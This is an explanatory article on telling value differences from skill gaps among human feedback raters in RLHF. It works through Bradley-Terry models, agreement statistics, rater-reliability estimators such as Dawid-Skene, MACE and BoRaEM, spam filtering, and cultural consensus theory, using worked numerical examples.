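# Telling differences in values from gaps in skill among human feedback raters

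## Why do human raters disagree?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training language models on people's judgments of their output. Developers adopted it because many qualities they want in an answer, such as tact or caution, are hard to write down as rules but fairly easy to recognise. The people who label, score or compare the outputs (raters) may be crowd workers, doctors or lawyers, and they often disagree. They differ in what they want from an answer, how much they know about its subject and how they interpret the instructions, and some are tired and click at random.

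These causes call for different remedies. A developer can rewrite a confusing instruction or send a technical question to someone trained to answer it. Neither step resolves a disagreement between raters who understand an answer equally well but want different things from it, so someone has to decide whose priorities the model will follow. But developers usually record only which response a rater chose, which doesn't show why the rater chose it.

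### From choices to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline for statisticians. The pipeline begins with a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and from examples of good answers. The model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two drafts than to write an ideal answer. They then train a reward model to predict which response people would prefer. This is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by a single numerical output. Finally, they adjust the original model to score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model but keep the formula that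 links scores to choices.

That formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score r and sets

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Only the gap between the two scores matters, so adding ten points to every response's score would not change the predicted split. Solving the formula for this gap gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who choose A. A 60/40 split therefore implies a gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.405.

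Two populations of raters can produce the same 60/40 split in pooled data for different reasons. In the first, 60% of raters like short answers and always choose A, while the other 40% like detail and always choose B, and nobody makes a mistake. In the second, all raters want the same thing from an answer, A provides it better, and each rater has a 60% chance of correctly choosing A. The reward model scores A 0.405 higher than B in both cases. A developer could collect more labels from the second population, take the majority and be confident that A is the better answer, but the 40% in the first population would still not be mistaken, however many labels the developer collected.

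Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that this problem is general. Anonymous forced choices determine the overall split and nothing else about the disagreement behind it. Their analysis also allows for a third kind of population, in which many raters have no preference but must choose because the form doesn't allow ties. If 20% of raters prefer A and the other 80% pick either response with equal probability, A again wins 60% of the time. Any procedure that uses only the pooled choices to distinguish two populations with the same split will be wrong at least half the time for at least one of them, no matter how many choices are collected.

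A Bradley-Terry probability can reflect stable differences between raters, not only erratic choices by each one. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives the formula from raters who are completely consistent. Each has a personal bias towards or against each response and always chooses accordingly. The population's choices follow the Bradley-Terry curve if those biases have a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped.

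Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but never reaches the reward model, such as who the rater was and which criterion they had in mind. They proved that, with enough comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by how often they beat the others on average. Developers who fit a reward model this way are therefore settling disagreements between raters by Borda count, perhaps without knowing it. The rule ignores how much each win matters. In the paper's hypothetical example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from customers who are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, the US aid programme for poorer students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which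 is a small convenience for most users but a serious loss for the few who need the money.

### Four causes

Raters can disagree because their values differ, so they see the same facts about a response but weigh its merits and faults differently. There may also be a competence gap, where some raters perceive those facts less accurately than others. Some disagreement may be noise, which is variation that would appear even if the same rater judged the same item again. Raters may also interpret a criterion such as "helpful" differently, with each applying their own interpretation consistently.

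Machine learning long treated all these causes of disagreement as one problem. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) argue that dissent was blamed on inept or biased raters partly because people confused different meanings of "bias". A rater whose labels are far from the group's average is biased in the statistical sense, but need not be prejudiced or mistaken. For example, a rater from a community that a hateful post targets may understand a phrase that most raters don't. This would be a gap in skill where the minority is more skilled, so a majority vote would produce the wrong label.

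A more formal treatment comes from survey research, where statisticians have long modelled an answer as a true value plus error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, carry the idea over to labelling and split a rater's error into the difficulty of the item, the rater's stable tendencies and passing lapses. They illustrate stable tendencies with the claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures: one rater marks it true on two occasions, and another, who lacks the medical knowledge, marks it false on both. For passing lapses they imagine a rater who accepts on Monday, so to speak, that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, and rejects it the next time. The split separates noise from everything lasting. It does less for the harder distinction, because the term for stable tendencies takes in expertise, carelessness and ideological leaning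 alike. (Chew and colleagues also extend the model to let the true label vary from rater to rater.)

Differences in how raters interpret a question are easy to mistake for differences in values, since both are stable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. All three might agree on which response has each quality, and even on which quality matters most to the user, but still give different labels. They propose fixing the question, whereas a real difference in values might justify tailoring the model to different users. Prompts can also be ambiguous. A person asked when Malaysia became independent may answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form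 Malaysia. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Hidden Consensus* to argue that a single reward target discards an answer that is correct under its own reading of the question.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images, revised its rater instructions over several pilot rounds, and the share of correctness judgments on which all three raters agreed rose from 0.61 to 0.75. Part of the original disagreement evidently came from the instructions. How much of this was misunderstanding is less certain, because detailed instructions can also tell raters which priorities to apply, which suppresses a disagreement over values without resolving it.

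### Splitting a disagreement into values and perceptions

A little algebra makes the distinction between values and competence exact. The notation is a working device, not a standard one from the literature. For each criterion, let w be the weight a rater gives it and b the amount by which the rater perceives A to be better than B, negative if A seems worse. The rater's score for A over B is the sum over criteria of weight times perceived merit, plus a noise term e:

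s = Σ w·b + e

A rater with a positive score chooses A. For two raters, the difference in scores then splits as follows:

s₁ − s₂ = Σ (w₁ − w₂)·(b₁ + b₂)/2 + Σ (w₁ + w₂)/2·(b₁ − b₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

Multiplying out the brackets confirms it, since the mixed products w₁b₂ and w₂b₁ cancel. The first sum, the value term, is the difference in the two raters' weights times their mean perception, and it is zero when their weights are the same. The second sum, the perception term, is the difference in what they perceive times their mean weight, and it is zero when they perceive the same things. Using means avoids arbitrarily choosing one rater as the baseline.

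Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about a medicine and it produces two answers. Answer A is more reassuring than B (+1 on reassurance) but contains a dosage error (−1 on accuracy, for anyone who spots it). Three people compare the answers, and for simplicity we assume their choices contain no random error.

| Rater | Weights (accuracy, reassurance) | Perceived merit of A over B (accuracy, reassurance) | Score | Choice |
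|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.7, 0.3 | −1, +1 | −0.4 | B |
| Lay rater | 0.7, 0.3 | 0, +1 | +0.3 | A |
| Third rater | 0.4, 0.6 | −1, +1 | +0.2 | A |

The nurse and the lay rater have identical priorities, so the 0.7 difference between their scores comes entirely from perception, because the lay rater did not see the error. The nurse and the third rater perceive the same things, so their difference of 0.6 comes entirely from values. The lay rater and the third rater both vote for A, and their scores differ by only 0.1, even though they disagree about what matters and about what the answer contains. Their scores are close because the value term of −0.45 and the perception term of +0.55 almost cancel.

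Telling all three raters about the dosage error would reveal the difference between the two who chose A. The lay rater's score would fall to −0.4, the same as the nurse's, and the lay rater would switch to B. The third rater already knew about the error and would still choose A. If the three stood for equal shares of a large pool, A's share of the votes would fall from two thirds to one third, and the Bradley-Terry gap would fall from +0.693 to −0.693, even though nobody's values had changed.

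The same example can illustrate the other two causes. On a bad afternoon, a noise term of +0.5 would move the nurse's score from −0.4 to +0.1 and produce a vote for A that the nurse would not repeat. A fourth rater might share the nurse's priorities for patients but think "helpful" in the instructions refers mainly to tone, and so score the answers with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. That rater would give the same label as the third rater, and only a clearer instruction would change it.

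A researcher can learn at most the sign of the score from a rater's choice, and even a finely graded score gives only the products of weights and perceptions. Accuracy adds zero to the score both for a rater who overlooks an error and for one who sees it but does not care. To fill in the table for real people, a researcher needs more information, such as an outside check on the dosage or a record of what each rater noticed. There may be no outside check for reassurance, which makes it hard to tell whether a rater sees less or wants something else.

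### What agreement statistics measure

Most projects that examine disagreement start by measuring agreement. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports 72.6% agreement among the raters who produced the training data and 77.3% in a separate group. The figure depends heavily on the items. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier project on text summaries, researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, about 80% of the easiest and about 95% of those they had discussed.

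With two options, coin-tossers would agree half the time, so Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains it as the proportion of agreement left once chance agreement is out of the account:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each choose A on 60 of 100 pairs, their expected agreement by chance is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If they give the same label on 70 pairs, kappa is (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

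Correcting for chance agreement can make kappa low when one label dominates, even if raters rarely disagree, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns for safety ratings. Suppose two raters each call 95 of 100 responses safe and agree on 92. Chance agreement is then 0.905, so kappa is only 0.16.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, to missing labels and to ordered scales, where small disagreements count less than large ones. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and falls below zero when raters disagree more than they would by chance. For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and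 Roaldsen, 2019) describes one version for consistency and another for absolute agreement. A rater who marks every response exactly one point lower than a colleague is perfectly consistent with them but not in absolute agreement, so a gap between the two versions reveals a systematic offset. The ICC cannot show whether the harsher rater has stricter standards or notices more flaws.

All four statistics have the same limit because they use only the labels. In both of the 60/40 populations described earlier, two raters drawn at random agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. In the dosage example, the nurse differs from each of the others by one label, and the statistics count that difference the same way whether it comes from a missed error or from different priorities. A developer who tracks individual raters over many items can learn more, since stable camps will show up as groups who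 agree among themselves, but trained and untrained raters would also form such camps.

To find out why raters disagree, researchers have had to look beyond agreement scores. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found ICCs between 0.087 and 0.295 when three psychiatrists scored chatbot responses on mental health, and an alpha of −0.203 on one factor. They then used interviews to investigate the cause. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports an average alpha of 0.070, which could suggest random clicking. The researchers then compared each rater's overall choices with the same rater's choices on single qualities of the writing. For six of the seven raters, choices on one quality matched the overall choices with a kappa between 0.47 and 0.83, far too closely for chance, and the quality that matched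 best varied from rater to rater. In their comments, some raters put narrative clarity above emotional immediacy, while others did the reverse. This is good evidence against noise and fair evidence that raters weighted the qualities differently, though they may also have perceived the qualities differently.

Such follow-up is uncommon. Jafari and colleagues cite a review of major RLHF papers, which found that most of the papers' methods sections gave no agreement figures.

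### An early attempt to sort the causes

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first systematic studies of why raters disagree in preference data. The researchers obtained the individual labels for two datasets that developers had previously released only in pooled form. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each response separately from 1 to 5. After setting aside cases in which every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference, the researchers found opposed preferences on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

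The researchers drew up ten categories from 100 disputed examples in each dataset, and three of them then classified 50 new examples from each. An example could fall into several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
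| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal versus another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences and not rater error. The dominance of length and format supports this conclusion and makes it hard to treat dissent as mere noise. But the categories mostly describe how the responses differ, which doesn't fully explain why the raters disagree. Someone may prefer the simpler of two explanations as a matter of taste, or because the technical one was too hard to follow. The errors category has the same ambiguity, as the researchers partly acknowledge, since raters may fail to detect an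 error, or detect it and judge its importance differently. The lay rater and the third rater in the dosage example would both fall into this category. No category covers noise, which would be hard to identify without repeated judgments. The classifiers also agreed only moderately among themselves, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether standard reward models can identify the pairs on which raters sharply disagree. In principle a Bradley-Terry model could, because a 60/40 split implies a gap of 0.405 between the two responses' scores and a 95/5 split implies a gap of 2.94. They trained models on each dataset, once on majority labels and once on every individual label, and checked whether small gaps picked out the disputed pairs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse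 than guessing. They favoured one response about as firmly when raters were divided as when raters agreed. Training on every label did not fix this, though models that predict a spread of scores did better.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same two datasets to estimate a reliability parameter for each rater, which measures how closely that person's choices follow the assumed correct answers. This requires knowing who gave each label. MultiPref identifies its raters but HelpSteer2 does not, so for HelpSteer2 the researchers had to treat a label's position in the list as a stand-in for a person.

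## What goes wrong when raters are scored by agreement?

A developer with an answer key can measure a rater's skill by counting mistakes. Preference data rarely come with a key, so developers usually score raters by how well their answers match everyone else's. The simplest way is to calculate each rater's average agreement with the others and drop the lowest scorers. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) point out in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* that removing the rater who disagrees most raises agreement among the rest whether or not that rater was wrong, so the method always seems to work and has no natural stopping point until only one rater remains. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give the extreme case of two raters who get every yes-or-no question wrong and therefore agree 100%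 of the time.

Statisticians have better methods, which estimate the right answers and each rater's skill together. These work well when every question has one right answer, but if raters want different things, the methods can give a careful rater the same score as a careless or hostile one.

### Estimating answers and skill together

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the standard method for patient records, where several doctors may record different answers from the same patient. The method estimates each doctor's error rates even when nobody knows the patient's true answer.

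Anyone who knew the true answers could count the errors, and anyone who knew the error rates could work out the most probable answers. The method starts with a guess and alternates between the two:

1. Guess the answers, for example by taking the majority label for each question.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates as if the guesses were correct. A rater who said "no" to 25 of the 100 questions whose guessed answer is "yes" gets an error rate of 25% on "yes" questions.
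3. Recalculate the probability of every answer in light of those error rates, so that accurate raters count for more.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. A question with an 89% chance of being a "no" now counts as 0.89 of a "no" and 0.11 of a "yes".

Step 3 is an application of Bayes's rule:

P(answer is t, given the labels) ∝ P(t) × Π P(rater j's label, given t)

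Here P(t) is the share of all questions with answer t, and the product runs over the raters who labelled the question. Passonneau and Carpenter work through a case in which two raters choose answer 1, a third chooses answer 2, and answer 1 is correct for only 20% of questions. If the correct answer is 1, the three raters would give these labels with probabilities 0.75, 0.65 and 0.1. If it is 2, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. The two products are 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768, so answer 2 has an 89% chance of being right even though two of the three raters chose answer 1. Much of this is due to the third rater's better record, since answer 2 would still have a 66% chance if both answers were equally common.

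Separate error rates for each answer also make biased raters useful, because a "no" from someone who says "yes" too readily is still good evidence. A rater who says "yes" 90% of the time whatever the truth has no influence, because each of their answers multiplies both products by the same factor.

The method depends on some strong assumptions. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies the key one as independence between raters' answers once the true answer is fixed, which means that raters don't tend to make the same mistakes. Lay raters who all overlook the same dosage error violate this assumption. The model would count their shared mistake as several independent votes for the flawed answer, and a nurse who caught the error would get a lower reliability score for disagreeing with them.

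The raters must also be better than chance on the whole. Reversing every yes-or-no answer and replacing each rater's accuracy p with 1 − p leaves the data exactly as probable as before. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) explains that researchers avoid this problem by assuming that every rater, the average rater, or one particular rater is right at least half the time. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that the model cannot tell true answers from false ones if too many raters always give the wrong answer.

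The method can also fail when skill depends on the subject. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) analyses a pool with two groups of raters, each expert on one type of item and ignorant about the other. In this case, a plain majority vote does better than Dawid and Skene's method, which gives each rater one set of error rates for all items. A feedback project that sends medical and programming questions to the same pool of nurses and programmers would have a similar problem.

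### Tasks with one right answer

MACE, or Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, is a simpler model designed to identify crowd workers who click through tasks for the money. Hovy and colleagues assume that on each item a rater either gives the correct label or "spams", choosing a label without regard to the truth. The model estimates how often each rater spams and which labels they favour when they do. The assumption is unrealistic, since honest raters also make mistakes, but it leaves fewer quantities to estimate.

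They tested MACE on three sets of crowd labels for which experts had supplied the answers. The raters had judged whether one text follows from another, which of two events came first, and which sense of a word a sentence uses. MACE's trust scores had correlations of 0.90 or 0.91 with raters' true accuracy on all three tasks. The correlations for average Cohen's kappa were 0.70, 0.80 and 0.13. The last was so low because nearly everyone had correctly chosen the same few labels. MACE improved the answers themselves by less. Its accuracy on the three tasks was 93%, 94% and 99%, compared with 90%, 93% and 99% for the majority vote.

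MACE's advantage over majority voting grows as the pool of raters gets worse. In simulations with 20 raters, Hovy and colleagues replaced good raters with spammers and found that MACE needed fewer good raters than majority voting to recover the right labels. Spammers who always chose the first option were harder to deal with than those who chose at random.

Such models can make crowd workers a good substitute for trained raters. Passonneau and Carpenter collected up to 25 crowd labels for each use of a word and applied Dawid and Skene's model. For most uses, the model gave one sense a high probability, including for words on which trained raters had agreed poorly. The crowd labels cost less than half as much as the conventional approach. The case for the models is strong for questions like these, where a dictionary sense either fits or doesn't, because they need no answer key and can find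 the right answer even when most raters are wrong.

### Skill in pairwise comparisons

For pairwise choices, researchers have added a measure of skill to the Bradley-Terry model. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced Crowd-BT, which gives each rater k a probability η of agreeing with the true preference:

P(k prefers i to j) = η·σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) + (1 − η)·σ(sⱼ − sᵢ)

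The s terms are the items' scores, and σ(x) is the Bradley-Terry probability for a score gap of x. A perfect rater has an η of 1, and a random clicker has an η of 0.5. A rater with an η of 0 consistently chooses the worse item, and the model automatically reverses their choices. Chen and colleagues describe such raters as malicious or poorly informed and add that they may have misunderstood the criteria, but do not consider that these raters may have wanted something else.

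Many later models multiply the score gap by the rater's skill instead:

P(w beats l) = σ(β_s(r_w − r_l))

Here β_s is the reliability parameter of rater s, and r_w and r_l are the scores of the winning and losing items. When two items' scores differ by 1, a rater with β = 1 chooses the higher-scoring item 73% of the time. This falls to 62% for β = 0.5, 50% for β = 0 and 27% for β = −1. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) describes earlier models that also give raters different noise levels and allow for some adversarial raters. Liu and colleagues note that RLHF researchers use β to measure reliability or expertise, although they list values and attention among other things that vary between raters.

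Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, developed an algorithm called BoRaEM to estimate β and the scores together. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it alternates. It first calculates a weight κ for each comparison, which replaces the awkward logistic curve with a simpler quadratic one. With the scores held fixed, each rater's reliability is then

β_s = Σd / (2Σκd²)

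where d is the current score of the item the rater chose minus the score of the one they rejected. A rater who mostly chooses high-scoring items gets a positive β. The algorithm then holds β fixed and solves a set of linear equations for new scores, in which raters with a large β count for more and raters with a negative β count in reverse.

Shejole and colleagues proved that each round increases the likelihood (the probability of the observed choices under the model) and that the estimates converge to a stationary point, which need not be the best solution overall. They also proved that within each round, every local optimum lies within a bounded distance of the best one, but only for scores between −0.1 and 0.1. In that range, two items' scores differ by at most 0.2, and even an ideal rater would choose the better item at most 55% of the time. Their software rescales the scores to a typical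 size of 1, so this second result doesn't cover the algorithm as they ran it.

Their experiments give better grounds for confidence. In the FaceAge dataset, 4,091 raters made about 250,000 choices about which of two people looked older, and the researchers could check the results against the people's real ages. BoRaEM ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, barely more than the plain Bradley-Terry model's 79.01%. The dataset's creators had already removed raters who failed easy test questions, which left little for the algorithm to fix. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, Crowd-BT did best, with 70.02%, ahead of BoRaEM with 69.59% and plain Bradley-Terry with 68.04%.

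The differences became large when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers to FaceAge. Some chose at random, some always favoured one side of the screen, and some deliberately gave wrong answers. A fourth test mixed all three kinds. BoRaEM and two similar models remained the most accurate as spammers rose to 44.4% of the pool, while plain Bradley-Terry became much less accurate. But in simulations with few comparisons and no adversaries, plain Bradley-Terry did better, because it has fewer quantities to estimate than models that include rater skill.

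### Adversaries and people with different values

Only the product of β and the score gap enters the formula. If every β and every score changes sign, the two minus signs cancel and the likelihood stays the same:

σ((−β)(−r_w + r_l)) = σ(β(r_w − r_l))

The data therefore fit two opposite rankings equally well, and the ideal raters under one are the adversaries under the other. Shejole and colleagues note this symmetry. They centre and rescale the scores and use a prior that pulls each β towards zero, but neither step favours one sign over the other. Only the starting point favours the positive sign, because they set every rater's β to +0.8. The first set of scores then treats all raters alike and follows the majority, and those who agree with the majority keep a positive β. This is sensible for judging ages, since most people can tell which of two faces is older, but for a question of values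 it defines skill by the majority's preferences.

Even with the ranking settled, β can't show why an individual rater disagrees with it. Suppose response A scores 1 higher than B. A saboteur with β = −1 chooses A with probability σ(−1), or 27% of the time. A careful rater with β = 1 and the opposite values, who scores B 1 higher than A, also chooses A with probability σ(−1). The two produce the same pattern of choices over any number of comparisons, so the algorithm gives both a β of −1.

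It then counts both raters' choices in reverse. This makes good use of the data if a rater misread the question and kept choosing the younger face. But when a careful rater chooses B because they value what B offers, the algorithm counts that choice as evidence for A, so the rater would serve their own preference better by not taking part.

Few people disagree with the majority about everything. Consider a careful rater who shares the majority's values on some pairs and has the opposite values on the rest, with a score gap of 1 throughout. The fitted β depends on how often this rater chooses the majority's favourite:

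| Share of pairs on which the rater shares the majority's values | Chooses the majority's favourite | Fitted β | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73% | 1 | Ideal rater |
| 75% | 62% | 0.47 | Unreliable rater |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | Random clicker |
| 25% | 38% | −0.47 | Partly adversarial |
| 0% | 27% | −1 | Adversary |

The rater is equally careful in every row. In the middle row, the chosen item's advantage d is +1 as often as it is −1, so the sum in the formula for β is zero. MACE would give a similar result, because choices that match the inferred truth only half the time on two-way questions look like spam. Dawid and Skene's model would give the rater's labels no weight if the disagreements were spread evenly over both answers.

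Someone who has labelled very little can also end up with a β near zero, since the prior in BoRaEM pulls β towards zero when there are few comparisons. A developer with enough data could distinguish some of these cases by looking at each topic separately. A random clicker would side with the majority about half the time on every topic, while the careful rater might agree on medical questions and disagree on political ones. A single β hides this pattern because it averages across topics. Other models, such as NUTMEG and those of cultural consensus theory, allow groups of raters to have different right answers.

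### What spam filters remove

Developers also use these scores to decide whom to exclude. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested how well this works on questions where honest people disagree. They needed datasets that kept the answers of known spammers, which most projects delete, and found only two suitable ones among the 22 they considered. One was DICES-350, in which 123 raters each judged the same 350 items for harmful language. The dataset's creators had identified 19 of the raters as spammers. The other was a survey about working on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a crowdsourcing site. Its 207 respondents included 40 known spammers.

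The researchers ranked the raters by MACE's competence score, by average Cohen's kappa with the other raters, and by CrowdTruth, which combines agreement with other raters and agreement with the pooled label. They then removed the lowest scorers under each method and checked how many were spammers. A filter that removes nobody correctly classifies 85% of the DICES raters and 81% of the MTurk raters, because most are genuine. On MTurk, no method beat that baseline, however many raters it removed. On DICES, MACE and kappa beat it when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and were most accurate at 2–4%. CrowdTruth quickly fell below it as more raters were removed.

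Many of the people removed were genuine raters with unusual opinions. As the filters removed more raters, the remaining answers generally became less varied, most of all with CrowdTruth. The average answers also moved away from those of the genuine raters. Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters based on their labels. That is at most 6 people in DICES and 10 in the MTurk survey, so even a perfect filter would leave more than two thirds of the spammers in place.

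The filters did badly partly because they target the wrong behaviour. Most real spammers varied their answers about as much as everyone else. The minority who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, which made them less random than honest raters, who read the items and answer different ones differently. Someone who always clicks "No" can agree with other raters quite often if "No" is the most common answer.

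To confirm this, the researchers replaced the real spammers with artificial ones. All three filters were good at detecting raters who clicked at random. When the artificial spammers always gave the most common answer, kappa and CrowdTruth failed on both datasets. MACE identified them perfectly on DICES but failed on MTurk, where most questions had the same most common answer, so the spammers seemed competent.

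The datasets' creators identified spammers through attention checks, metadata and labelling behaviour, and Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that some of those judgments may be wrong. If the creators mistook an honest dissenter for a spammer, a filter that removed that rater would be counted as correct. The researchers suggest using evidence other than agreement, such as how long a rater spent on the task or how they answered test questions with known answers. A test question can reveal carelessness without penalising an unusual opinion, if it has only one correct answer.

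### Reliability scores in model training

Scoring raters by agreement can also change what a language model learns. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* applies Dawid and Skene's method to the helpfulness ratings in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where the possible answers for each pair are that A is better, B is better, or they tie. A rater's reliability is their estimated accuracy averaged over these three answers. The researchers discard the inferred ties and train on the inferred preferences, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. With their scaling coefficient set to 1, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split pair gets 0.5.

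The 227 MultiPref raters had an average reliability of 0.646, and most scored between 0.5 and 0.8. The researchers found that scores below 0.4 came mainly from raters who had labelled too few pairs for the method to estimate their reliability properly, though these raters could be mistaken for careless or hostile ones. A developer who banned the lowest scorers would mostly have banned newcomers and occasional workers. The six label positions used in place of raters in HelpSteer2 scored between 0.479 and 0.699, but it is unclear whose reliability those scores measure.

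In MultiPref, the share of pairs treated as ties rose from 12% under simple pooling to 29%, and in HelpSteer2 it rose from 12% to 32%. The researchers see this as removing ambiguous, noisy examples. But a pair can also divide raters with firm, opposite preferences, and calling it a tie removes their disagreement from the training data. This may have happened here, since Zhang and colleagues found that length and format caused many of the disagreements in these same datasets.

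Training on the reweighted data did improve benchmark results. In all 12 combinations of dataset, base model and training method that the researchers tried, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 0.06 to 11.7 percentage points. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, one Llama model trained on MultiPref improved from 43.7% to 46.6%. Dropping the pairs on which raters had reported the least confidence brought it to 45.2%, about half the gain, without any estimate of reliability. Both benchmarks reduce quality to a single win rate, so a method could do well on them either by removing raters' mistakes or by moving the training data towards the most common taste.

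## Can a model allow several right answers and still measure skill?

A careful rater with unusual values gets a low score from any model that assumes every question has one right answer. Other models let each group of raters have its own right answers and measure a rater's skill against their own group. With enough raters in each group, such models can distinguish a careful dissenter from someone who clicks at random. They can't show why the groups differ, because a mistake shared by a whole group looks the same in the data as a shared value.

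### Marking a test without the answers

The idea comes from anthropology. An anthropologist who asks villagers which diseases are contagious wants to learn the local classification, but doesn't know in advance what it is or which villagers know it best. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) introduced cultural consensus theory, which estimates both the classification and how well each villager knows it from how often villagers give the same answer.

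The theory assumes that the same answer key applies to everyone, that people answer independently, and that each person has a fixed chance, called their competence (D), of knowing any given answer. On a true/false question, someone who doesn't know the answer guesses and is right half the time.

Two people both know the answer with probability D₁D₂, and then they always match. In every other case at least one of them is guessing, so they match half the time. The overall match rate is therefore

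M = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/2

which rearranges to

2M − 1 = D₁D₂

The left side is the match rate corrected for guessing. It is 1 when two people always match and 0 when they match half the time.

Suppose three people match on 81.5%, 72.5% and 67.5% of questions, pair by pair. The corrected rates are D₁D₂ = 0.63, D₁D₃ = 0.45 and D₂D₃ = 0.35. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives D₁² = 0.63 × 0.45 / 0.35 = 0.81, so D₁ is 0.9. The others follow as 0.63 / 0.9 = 0.7 and 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5. (Competences of −0.9, −0.7 and −0.5 would fit equally well, but the theory doesn't allow negative competence.)

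The competences then determine how much each person's answer counts. If there is no bias towards "true" or "false", the correct weight is ln((1 + D)/(1 − D)), which is 2.94, 1.73 and 1.10 for these three people. If the first says "true" and the other two say "false", "true" wins by 2.94 to 2.83.

Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 students who took a 40-question general knowledge quiz. The competences they estimated from matches alone correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores, and the inferred key was right on 39 questions. The exception was a false statement that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton. Most of the students believed it, so the method treated it as true and counted the students who knew better as wrong.

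### Testing for a single answer key

Three people give three equations with three unknowns, so no equations are left to check the assumptions. But twenty people give 190 equations with only 20 unknowns, and these will roughly agree with one another only if the people share an answer key. Researchers can therefore test whether there is a shared answer key, which is assumed in Dawid and Skene's method.

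To do so, they put the corrected match rates in a table with a row and a column for each person. If everyone shares a key, every entry is the product of two people's competences, so one number per person explains the whole table. Factor analysis looks for sets of numbers that explain the table in this way. Each set is called a factor, and a person's number is their loading on that factor. The factor's eigenvalue measures how much of the table it explains. A shared key should produce one large eigenvalue, several much smaller ones, and no negative loadings on the first factor. A common rule of thumb requires the first eigenvalue to be more than three times the second. In the quiz they were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of about 5.1.

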